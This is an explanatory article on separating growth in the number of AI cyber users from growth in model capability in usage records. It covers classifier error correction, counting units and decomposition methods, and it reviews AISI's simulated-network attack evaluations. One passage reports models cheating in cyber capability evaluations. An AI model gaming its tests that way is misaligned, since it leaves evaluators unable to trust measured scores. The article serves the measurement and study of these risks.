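# How to tell more cyber use of AI from more capable cyber use in deployment data

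## What a count of cyber sessions shows and what it hides

Companies that sell access to AI models keep records of how customers use them, and some of that use involves computer security. Programmers look for flaws in their own code, professional testers break into networks with the owner's permission, and criminals break in without it. A company can count the security work in each month by running its records through a classifier, a program (now usually another AI model) that sorts text into categories. The count goes up when more people use the product, but it can also go up because people get more done with it, which may call for a different response from governments and security teams.

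Suppose a company's classifier finds 40,000 cyber sessions in one month and 150,000 in a later month. The company may have gained new users who each do about what the existing users did. The same users may have started opening the tool every day instead of once a week after a price cut. Or a better model may be finishing jobs that the old one failed at, so users hand over work they used to do themselves. The increase is consistent with any of these explanations or any combination of them.

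The session count is an even weaker guide to what users achieve, because a better model can lower the count. Someone who needed five sessions to reproduce a flaw may now need one, which lowers the count by four for the same result.

### Agents, sessions and two kinds of capability

An *agent* is an AI model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. For example, an agent checking an image-reading library for memory errors can compile the code, feed it malformed files and investigate the crashes. A *session* is one stretch of work with an agent, such as an afternoon a user spends checking that library. A *cyber session* is one that the classifier labels security-related, whether its purpose is defence or attack.

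The *scaffold* is the code, tools and standing instructions built around the model so that it can carry out a task in many steps. For the image library, it might include a debugger, a program that generates malformed files, and a notes file where the agent lists the crashes it has already examined. With a poor scaffold, the same model may lose track of the task after twenty commands.

*Elicitation* is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools and repeated tries. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows how much it matters. AISI limited each attempt at its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt.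 Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

*Evaluated capability* is what a model achieves on a fixed set of test tasks run by a developer or an institute. For example, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model had a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. *Realized capability* is what users get done with a model, measured as success on tasks of stated difficulty. For the invented company, it might be the share of sessions starting from a crash report of a given difficulty that end with a reproduced flaw.

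Developers set their safeguards (refusals, filters, limits on who gets access) largely by evaluated capability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and execute a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, based on preliminary evaluations, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, then an upcoming model. The definition does not depend on how many customers attempt these things or how often they succeed.

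This matters because tests don't reliably find the most that anyone could get out of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with an advisory panel from over 30 countries, lists this among the gaps in the evidence on cyberattacks. According to the report, third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-deployment testing had measured. One of its references, a 2025 post by the security company XBOW, claims in its title that GPT-5's performance doubled. XBOW's business is building such scaffolds, so the size of the gain deserves some caution. The mechanism is plausible, though, because thousands of users have months to work with a model and can each adapt the tools to one narrow job, while an evaluator has only weeks and a general-purpose scaffold.

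Evaluations can also overstate realized capability. Bengio and colleagues note that a test overstates ability if the model's training data included the test data. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and undetected cheating can inflate scores. Customers also face refusals and filters that evaluators often switch off. Realized capability may therefore be higher or lower than evaluated capability, and it has to be measured separately.

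Statistics on attacks are a poor substitute, because a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI, from an unrelated cause or simply from better detection. Most of what outsiders know about attackers' use of AI comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, and Bengio and colleagues find that these sources rarely permit confident attribution. They cite, for instance, a 92.7% increase in the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families, but judge AI's contribution to the trend in data and credential theft to be limited and probably secondary to other factors. Laboratory tests and crime figures therefore both leave out what users achieve with a given model. Usage records come closer to showing this, if the analyst looks beyond the total.

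### A success rate on one fixed task

A count of 150,000 cyber sessions could include 15,000 successes or 100,000. Tests on a fixed task measure how often a model succeeds. AISI's best-known example is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of 4 subnets and about 20 machines, and an attack that takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model works alone, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

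In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts. Since the network, the goal and the token budget stayed the same, growth in the number of users cannot explain the change, though it could explain a rise in a count of sessions.

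Ten attempts are very few, though. If both checkpoints were equally able, a difference at least this large would still turn up more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.37). The count for GPT-5.5 has also varied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's first figure as 2 of 10, while AISI's May post gives 3 of 10. Results from a second simulation, the industrial network "Cooling Tower", make it more likely that Mythos Preview really improved, because the earlier checkpoint could not finish it and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

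The May result is a reason for caution when reading usage records by model name, because a log that stores only the product name would merge versions of quite different ability. AISI remarks that notable jumps do not always need a new release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger April one.

Later models have gone further. The Decoder reported that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, introduces a new task, "Zero Energy", a better-defended simulated network in which the designers planted no route to compromise. The table compares AISI's counts; those for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity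 simulation*.

| Simulated network | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
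| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results of any model tested on one network but never solved the other, so a success rate for "network attacks" can't be interpreted without knowing which network was attacked. For the same reason, the change from 6 of 10 in May to 12 of 12 in December doesn't show how fast ability rose. A higher success rate on a harder task points to a rise in ability, but measuring the size of that rise requires a task that both models attempted. The problem is worse in usage records, because users choose their own tasks and tend to choose harder ones as models improve. Measuring success in those records requires separate methods.

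Even a perfect score on a fixed task shows only what a model can do under test conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in the Zero Energy tests, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to block at the start. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

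Results also depend on the choice of test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI also calls one of its test networks "hardened", but the same model broke into that network in every run it finished. Both findings can be true if the targets differed enough, which they probably did.

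AISI's test conditions raised the models' results in some ways and lowered them in others. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI treats its results as a minimum. Help Net Security adds that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could all improve them, and that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. That last omission is the most important one for judging realized capability, because the typical cyber session involves a person.

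### Questions that usage records can answer

The invented company can tell from its own records how many accounts ran cyber sessions, how many sessions each ran, which model answered, how long the work took and whether the user came in through a chat site or a coding agent. It can also check whether the growth from 40,000 to 150,000 came from accounts that already existed in the first month. With agents, it can often see part of the outcome, because the commands and their results pass through the model. For example, if an agent feeds a malformed file to the image library and the library crashes, the crash is in the transcript. A chat session in which the user only asks for advice contains much less, because the user tries the advice elsewhere.

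Other information is missing from the records. One person may hold several accounts, or a whole team may share one. A transcript seldom shows whether a user who claims to be testing a client's network has a client. Users can also move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, leaving no records with the companies that made them. These models can be cheap. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on a simulated network at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a company's heaviest security users moved to such a model, the company's count would fall even though they were still using AI for security work.

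Totals are also a poor measure of severity. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. An operation like that might add very few sessions to a monthly count of 150,000, and each would count the same as a student's practice session.

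The largest gap in a count of sessions is what happens after each session ends. Suppose the agent working on the image library produces a file that crashes it in a way an attacker could exploit. The user may be the library's maintainer and release a fix, or may report the flaw to the maintainer, who finds that somebody else reported it a month ago. The user may also be a criminal who sends the file to a target. That attack can still fail, since, as AISI notes in a passage that Mathur quotes, a real attacker has to gain initial access and "avoid or outpace any detection". All of these sessions can leave the same transcript, and the company would count each of them once.

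## Choosing the unit to count and labelling cyber work

A company that reports 150,000 cyber sessions has chosen to count sessions rather than messages or accounts, and to use a classifier to identify which sessions involve security. Either choice can create apparent growth or hide real growth.

### Messages, tool calls, sessions, tasks and accounts

A *message* is one piece of text from the user, and a *tool call* is one action by the agent, such as running a command or opening a file. These are the smallest units in the records, and a session usually contains several of each. A *task* is the whole job the user wants done, however many sessions it takes. An *account* is a registered login.

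Take the user who once needed five sessions to reproduce a flaw and who, with a better agent, later needs only one for another flaw of the same difficulty. These are invented counts for the two jobs:

| Unit | Earlier month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the user | 60 | 3 |
| Tool calls | 40 | 200 |
| Sessions | 5 | 1 |
| Tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Accounts | 1 | 1 |

The user achieved the same result both times, but tool calls rose fivefold, while sessions fell by 80% and messages by 95%. The number of accounts stayed the same, but it would also have stayed the same if the user had reproduced ten flaws in the later month.

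Gaps of this size occur in practice. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared how people produce blog posts and articles on its products. The median conversation in its chat product and in Cowork, its agent for general office work, took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, had one human prompt. If writers moved from chat to Claude Code, the message count would fall sharply while the number of articles stayed the same.

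Messages are a better unit for a chatbot, where most activity is text going back and forth. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later. Even for a chatbot, the total grows when conversations get longer as well as when more people have them.

Session counts depend on the rule that ends a session. If the company closes a session after 30 minutes of inactivity, a user who comes back from a long lunch starts a second one. Agents can also start helper agents that work in parallel, and a system that logs each helper separately could count one request as ten sessions. To compare months, the company has to set these rules before the first month or apply the new rules to the old records.

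Tasks are the unit closest to what users achieve, but they are the hardest to count. A user may plan an attack exercise on the chat site, run it in a coding agent and return to it a week later. A classifier can try to group one account's sessions by target, but each wrong grouping adds an error to the count.

Counting accounts can overstate or understate the number of separate users. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for summarising usage, which found a large group of conversations from many accounts, all requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. Anthropic investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. It also found accounts that were reselling access to its models, so one account could represent many people.

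The session is usually the best base unit for cyber work, because it contains enough context for a classifier to recognise the work and sometimes to see how it ended. The company should store the account with each session, and the task where it can. Its sampling method should suit the question. Anthropic's report on expertise in Claude Code analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people over roughly six months. That is 1.7 sessions per person, which is too low to be people's actual usage, since the same report puts average use at 20 hours a week. To learn how many sessions each account runs, an analyst has to sample accounts and count all their sessions. Chatterji and colleagues drew separate samples for a similar reason, one that gave heavy users more weight and another with up to six messages from each user.

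### What different products let an analyst see

The product also limits which units can be counted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from two sources. The first was the API, through which customers connect their own software to the model. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably join separate API requests into sessions, so the researchers examined a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls, each with its surrounding context. The second was Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The study's findings on experienced users come mainly from Claude Code, but people use it overwhelmingly for software engineering, so its data is less informative about other kinds of work.

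A sample of tool calls gives extra weight to long jobs, as Anthropic points out. If one agent makes 400 calls while probing a network and another makes 4 to answer a question about firewall settings, the network job is 100 times as likely to supply any given call in the sample. If developers then changed the network agent's scaffold to check every result twice, security's share of tool calls would rise even if the number of jobs stayed the same.

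Session counts leave a gap for cyber work. Specialists who build their own scaffolds generally need the API, where the company can't count sessions, and the sessions it can count come from a general coding tool. On the API, an analyst could instead count the customers that made at least one cyber tool call on a given day. That count doesn't grow when an agent takes more steps, but it misses growth within each customer. Watching only one product can also mislead. The March Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) describes coding work moving out of the company's chat site, so a fall in coding there doesn't necessarily mean people used the models less for code.

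### How a language model labels a session

To label sessions, the company writes instructions that define the category, gives them to a language model with the transcript, and stores the answer. The instructions must cover borderline cases, such as whether fixing a broken login page counts as security work. Chatterji and colleagues ran such classifiers on messages after another tool had removed personal details, and no researcher read the messages. The team also gave the classifiers part of the preceding conversation, because a message like "try it again" makes no sense on its own.

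*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Pinterest, the image-sharing site. The system's model returns a label, a short reason and a confidence score. The reasons can later help explain why a count jumped.

In Clio, a model summarises each conversation, an algorithm groups similar summaries into clusters, and another model gives each cluster a title. This is a good way to find unexpected uses, but a weaker basis for a trend, because a new run can divide the same work into different clusters, and Tamkin and colleagues note that several clusters may describe the same behaviour. A monthly count of cyber sessions needs a fixed written definition.

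A classifier can be accurate overall and still give an unreliable count of cyber sessions. In a test on 19,476 artificial transcripts, Clio reconstructed the known categories with 94% accuracy. But if only 1% of sessions involve security, a classifier that never applies the cyber label is 99% accurate and misses every security session.

### Why rare categories suffer most

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of cyber sessions that it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of all other sessions that it labels as non-cyber. Suppose the invented company's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The company runs it on 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1%, or 10,000, are cyber.

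The classifier catches 9,000 of the 10,000 cyber sessions. It also wrongly flags 9,900 (1%) of the other 990,000. The company therefore reports 18,900 cyber sessions, nearly twice the true number, and only 48% of them are cyber.

Medical researchers face this problem when they test for uncommon infections. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) shows that if 1% of people have antibodies, a test with 100% sensitivity and 99% specificity will, on average, put the figure at nearly 2%. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about harmful posts. When one view in a thousand involves a violation, a false-positive rate of only 0.1% means that roughly half of the flagged views are flagged wrongly.

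The same error rates would matter little for a common category. If 30% of the sessions were cyber, the classifier would flag 277,000, and more than 97% of those flags would be right.

Suppose the company updates its classifier and specificity falls from 99% to 98%. Wrong flags double to 19,800, and the total rises 52% to 28,800 with no change in use. For the 30% category, the same drop in specificity would raise the count by less than 3%.

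Growth elsewhere in the product has a similar effect. If the company's traffic doubles to 2,000,000 sessions and all the new sessions are about cooking and homework, the original classifier flags 28,900 sessions, a 53% rise with no increase in security work. The count can also understate real growth. If cyber sessions double to 20,000 while total traffic stays at 1,000,000, the count rises by only 47%, because the number of wrong flags stays almost constant.

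Sessions near the edge of the category are especially likely to be flagged wrongly. Tamkin and colleagues found that one of Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged several clusters of harmless programming questions, often related to security or networking, and had often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. That classifier was meant to detect harm rather than a topic, so its error rates don't apply to a count of cyber sessions, but similar mistakes are likely.

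### Correcting the count

If the company knows both error rates, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the true share. The standard method is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models. The flagged share consists of correct and wrong flags:

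flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented example, the flagged share is 0.0189, so the corrected share is (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.01, which matches the true figure of 10,000 sessions. After the update, the flagged share is 0.0288, and (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) again gives 0.01. If the analyst mistakenly leaves the specificity at 99%, the result is about 21,100 sessions, more than double the true figure.

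With the correction, the company knows how many sessions were cyber, but not which ones. This is a problem for measuring success, because more than half of the 18,900 flagged sessions are still not cyber.

In practice, the company has to estimate the error rates by having experts label a *calibration set* of sessions and comparing their labels with the classifier's. The estimate needs to be precise. Suppose the experts label 1,000 sessions as not cyber, and the classifier flagged 10 of them. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the false-flag rate is then about 0.5% to 1.8%. Even if sensitivity is exactly 90%, the corrected number of cyber sessions could be from under 1,000 to about 15,000. With 10,000 such sessions and 100 wrong flags, the range narrows to roughly 7,600 to 12,000. For this reason, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a confidence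 interval with the corrected figure.

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the formula gives a negative share whenever the flagged share is lower than the false-positive rate. An analyst who assumed a specificity of 98% in the first month, when it was 99%, would get about −1,250 cyber sessions. The formula's denominator is small when the classifier barely separates cyber sessions from the rest. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable and the intervals can widen sharply.

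The error rates must refer to the same unit as the count. A classifier that is right about 99% of single messages can still be wrong about many more than 1% of sessions if one wrongly flagged message is enough to label a session of 50 messages. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges that check customer-service-style agents, mixes units in one illustration and notes that the illustration's result is therefore good only as an order of magnitude. It also warns that if a judge misses most cases, a measured rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate.

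Choosing the calibration set is also difficult, because a random sample of 2,000 sessions would include only about 20 cyber ones, too few to estimate sensitivity well. Dobi and colleagues deal with rare violations by sampling more heavily from posts that another model rates as risky, then weighting each post to correct for the uneven sampling. In production, this made violations 6 to 11 times as common in their samples.

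AI companies would also need experts to read customers' sessions, which raises a privacy problem that Pinterest mostly avoids. Anthropic said in the autonomy study that privacy constraints kept it from manually inspecting the underlying data, though it validated its labels on internal data where it could. Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers on public conversations. This is better than no check, but public chats may contain fewer borderline security questions than coding-agent traffic, and in the invented example, a difference of half a percentage point in specificity changes the answer by more than half.

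### Running both classifier versions on the same sample

When the company replaces its classifier, it should run the old and new versions on the same stored sample of sessions. In the invented sample, the old version flags 18,900 of 1,000,000 sessions and the new one flags 28,800. Since the sessions are identical, the whole difference comes from the classifier. If the company instead compared last month's count from the old version with this month's count from the new one, it couldn't separate this difference from any real change in use.

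Multiplying all the old counts by the ratio, 1.52, gives wrong results when the share of cyber work changes. In a month with 4% cyber sessions, the old version would flag 45,600 of 1,000,000 sessions and the new one 55,200, a ratio of only 1.21. The company should instead relabel a stored sample from every month it wants to compare, or estimate the new version's error rates and apply the correction.

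Pinterest does much of this routinely. According to Dobi and colleagues, it keeps the labelling model at a fixed version when possible, records which model and instructions produced each label, and checks every model update against examples that experts have labelled. When a measured rate jumps, the team relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts. If the labeller was biased, the team corrects the figures for the affected days.

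An unchanged classifier's error rates can also drift, because the transcripts change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that a calibration can carry over from one model's output to another's only if the judge has the same error rates on both. For example, a newer coding agent might run a security scanner on every project unasked, and a classifier tuned on older transcripts might flag all of those sessions. The company therefore needs some freshly labelled sessions from each period.

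### Dual-use work and test traffic

Much security work is *dual-use*, meaning defenders and attackers do the same things. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used library for building websites. OpenAI may flag this request or have the model offer a safer alternative, and it directs users who need authorisation to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

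From the transcript, a classifier can usually identify an activity, such as finding a flaw, writing an exploit or running one against a live system, but it often can't identify the purpose. The company should store activity and purpose as separate labels and allow "unclear" for purpose. It should also not use its safety alerts to count cyber work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page says that automated detection can mistake legitimate work for misuse and that OpenAI is still adjusting its classifiers, which will change the number of alerts.

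Tests produce many sessions that look like attacks. Among the example clusters Anthropic published in the autonomy study, the one it rated riskiest on average, at 6.0 out of 10, involved planting hidden code to steal API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a service. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were evaluations, and says several of the highest-risk clusters appear to be security evaluations. It couldn't separate tests from real operations by looking at single tool calls.

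One evaluation can generate a lot of traffic because evaluators repeat each exercise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports 16 attempts at every capture-the-flag challenge. It also reports 3 attempts at each of 34 challenges from CVE-Bench, a public set of vulnerable web applications, for a total of 102 simulated attacks by one model. A developer can easily exclude its own tests, but outside firms run similar ones through ordinary accounts. If one firm tried 200 exercises 16 times each, it would add 3,200 sessions to the invented company's first month, equal to 8% of the 40,000 it counted.

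The company can ask evaluators to register their accounts and look for long runs of sessions that start with the same text. It shouldn't delete these runs automatically, because automated abuse is repetitive too. Tamkin and colleagues describe Anthropic's investigation of a network of accounts that had all used the same complex prompt structure. It is safer to publish the count both with and without suspected tests.

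### Accounts and groups missing from published data

Research samples often leave out the people who matter most for security. Chatterji and colleagues excluded banned and deactivated accounts, deleted conversations, users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, users who gave an age under 18, and anyone who wasn't logged in. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but attackers are more likely than other users to be banned, and careful ones can delete conversations or opt out. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their general usage results, so professional security teams are probably underrepresented.

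Removing banned accounts from the sample can also make cyber use appear to grow. Suppose the invented company has 10,000 cyber sessions in each of two months a year apart, including 1,000 from accounts that it will eventually ban. By the time it draws the sample, it has banned the accounts behind all 1,000 of those sessions in the older month, but only 200 in the recent one. The sample shows 9,000 sessions and then 9,800, a rise of 9% that comes entirely from the delay in banning accounts. To avoid this, the company should keep banned accounts in its internal counts, or remove a session only if it banned the account within a fixed time after that session, such as 30 days.

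Privacy rules remove small groups as well. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and in the autonomy study Anthropic discarded clusters with too few customers or tool calls. A new attack technique that only a handful of people use will therefore not appear in the data, and it may seem to emerge suddenly once enough people use it. If the minimum were 50 accounts, a technique that grew from 40 accounts to 60 would go from 0 to 60 in the published data, although its actual growth was 50%.

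This problem is smaller for Anthropic's safety staff, because they run Clio without the minimums and can trace results to accounts. But Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single extreme case of misuse. Outsiders usually see only the filtered version. In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that lets external researchers run studies on its usage data through Clio.

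*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) demonstrated on a local copy of Clio that minimum group sizes don't guarantee privacy either. *Urania* (2025) instead proposes *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published result. Google has since used this approach in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of requests to its image generator. Differential privacy usually works by adding random noise, and the same amount of noise distorts a small count more than a large one. An error of 30 sessions hardly matters in a count of 150,000, but it could change a technique's count from 40 to 10 or 70, which would look like a sharp fall or rise in its use.

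## Splitting growth into more users, more sessions and more success

After correcting its count of cyber sessions, a company can work out how much of the growth came from additional users. For any month, this equation holds:

successful sessions = active accounts × sessions per account × success rate

An *active account* is one that ran at least one cyber session during the month. The *success rate* is the share of cyber sessions in which the user achieved their aim. The equation is true by definition, whatever caused the growth.

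In the invented company's first month, 10,000 accounts ran 4 cyber sessions each, and 20% of the 40,000 sessions succeeded. In the later month, 30,000 accounts ran 5 each, and 24% of the 150,000 sessions succeeded. Successful sessions rose from 8,000 to 36,000.

Accounts grew by 200%, sessions per account by 25% and the success rate by 20%. Successes grew by 350%, more than the 245% those percentages add up to, because the factors multiply (3 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 4.5). The additional accounts also ran sessions at the higher number per account, and those sessions succeeded at the higher rate.

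### Where the two margins come from

Growth from more accounts is growth at the *extensive margin*, and growth from each account doing more is growth at the *intensive margin*. Both terms are common in labour economics. Heckman's *Shadow Prices, Market Wages and Labor Supply* (1974) modelled the probability that a woman works and the number of hours she works. Cogan's *Fixed Costs and Labor Supply* (1981) added that starting work has a cost, however few hours a person works. According to *Extensive and Intensive Margins of Labour Supply* (Blundell, Bozio and Laroque, 2011), research before Cogan's had left this cost out and so overestimated how strongly married women's hours respond to wages.

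Blundell and colleagues used the two margins to compare countries. In 1977, people aged 16 to 74 worked about 1,150 hours a year on average in both France and the United States. By 2007, the average had risen by 165 hours in the United States and fallen by 195 in France. Most of the American increase (148 to 150 hours) came from more people working, while most of the French decrease (183 to 185 hours) came from shorter hours per worker.

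The margins can also move in opposite directions. Among French women aged 30 to 54, employment rose and hours per worker fell, so the group's total hours rose by less than employment did.

In trade economics, the margins usually describe exports. *The Intensive Margin in Trade* explains that in Paul Krugman's 1980 model every firm exports to every country, so exports can vary only through the amount each firm sells. Marc Melitz's 2003 model added a fixed cost of exporting, which keeps some firms from exporting. *Deconstructing Gravity* splits US exports to each country into the number of exporting firms and average sales per firm. This closely resembles splitting total sessions into the number of accounts and sessions per account.

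*The Variety and Quality of a Nation's Exports* (Hummels and Klenow, 2005) uses "extensive margin" to mean a wider set of goods, and finds that it explains around 60% of the greater exports of larger economies. It treats higher quality as a separate possibility. An AI company could likewise use the term for new kinds of security task instead of new accounts, so it should say which it is counting.

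The split also depends on the length of the counting period, as Blundell and colleagues point out for work. Suppose 1,000 accounts each run one session every four weeks, with sessions spread evenly across the weeks, and later run one every week. Counted over four weeks, active accounts stay at 1,000 and sessions per account rise from 1 to 4, so the growth is entirely intensive. Counted by the week, active accounts rise from 250 to 1,000 and sessions per account stay at 1, so the same growth is entirely extensive.

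Duplicate accounts also move growth between the number of users and sessions per user. If 5,000 of the invented company's 30,000 accounts were second logins, the true figures would be 25,000 users with 6 sessions each. Total sessions and the success rate would stay the same.

### Changing one factor at a time

Cyber sessions rose by 110,000 between the two months. The 20,000 additional accounts would have added 80,000 sessions at the old rate of 4 each. One more session per account would have added 10,000 at the original count of 10,000 accounts. The remaining 20,000 are the additional accounts' fifth sessions, which required both more accounts and more sessions per account.

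Blundell and colleagues write that there is "no obvious way" to divide such a change between the two factors, and they report a range for each. For the invented company, between 80,000 and 100,000 of the new sessions came from the additional accounts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 came from more sessions per account. The ranges for American and French hours were narrow because at least one of the two factors had changed little, but the ranges are wide when accounts triple.

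Analysts often hide this ambiguity by changing one factor at a time. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes how banks use this method to help explain why a loss forecast was wrong. In its simplified example, a model predicts sales of 16 units at $2 each, for a total of $32, but the business sells 10 units at $1 each, for a total of $10. Correcting the price first attributes $16 of the $22 error to price and $6 to volume. Correcting the volume first attributes $12 to volume and $10 to price, so the larger source of error depends on the order.

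With three factors there are six possible orders. The table shows how many of the invented company's 28,000 additional successes each factor gets.

| Order of changes | Accounts | Sessions per account | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, sessions, success | 16,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Accounts, success, sessions | 16,000 | 7,200 | 4,800 |
| Sessions, accounts, success | 20,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
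| Sessions, success, accounts | 24,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Success, accounts, sessions | 19,200 | 7,200 | 1,600 |
| Success, sessions, accounts | 24,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Average of the six (rounded) | 19,867 | 4,467 | 3,667 |
| Logarithmic split | 20,452 | 4,154 | 3,394 |

The higher success rate accounts for 1,600 successes if it comes first in the calculation and 6,000 if it comes last. With correct arithmetic, a company could attribute 6% of the growth to the success rate if it wanted to play down its model's ability, or 21% if it wanted to advertise it.

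### Splits that do not depend on the order

One remedy is to average each factor's share over all the orders, as in the second-to-last row. This average is the *Shapley value*, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain among players. According to *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), a study of the growth of service industries, it is the only method that does not depend on the order, treats all the factors alike and adds up exactly to the total change. For the invented company, it attributes 71% of the growth to accounts, 16% to sessions per account and 13% to the success rate.

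The other remedy uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Successes grew by a factor of 4.5, which is 3 × 1.25 × 1.2. In natural logarithms:

1.504 = 1.099 + 0.223 + 0.182

Dividing each part by 1.504 gives 73% for accounts, 15% for sessions per account and 12% for the success rate. To turn the shares into numbers of successes, the analyst multiplies each logarithm by the same weight:

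weight = (36,000 − 8,000) ÷ (ln 36,000 − ln 8,000) ≈ 18,616

Mei and Lin call this method the Logarithmic Mean Divisia Index and cite Ang's 2005 work. The two remedies are closely related. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) applies the Shapley method to the logarithm of output instead of output itself. For a simple product like this one, using the logarithm gives exactly the logarithmic shares, because every order of changing the factors then gives the same answer.

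The logarithmic split also doesn't depend on how the analyst groups the factors. If the company combines sessions per account and success rate into successes per account, the Shapley figure for accounts changes from 19,867 to 20,000, while the logarithmic figure stays at 20,452. The company can also divide a factor further. Suppose 1% of its 1,000,000 accounts did cyber work in the first month, and 1.5% of its 2,000,000 accounts did in the later month. The 73% for accounts then divides into 46% from growth in total accounts and 27% from the larger share of accounts doing cyber work.

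Zero has no logarithm, so if a group of accounts had no successes in the first month, the analyst would have to replace the zero with a small number. The smaller that number, the more of the growth the formula would assign to the success rate. Mei and Lin suggest testing several values. The Shapley method works with zeros and is the better choice for small groups.

Averaging also hides how much the orders disagree. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) examines a common method for splitting the gap between two groups' average outcomes into a part explained by their characteristics and a remainder. The choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. According to the paper, a researcher may want to know when this happens, but the Shapley average doesn't show it. The company should therefore publish all three factors for both months so that readers can calculate the shares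 and the range themselves.

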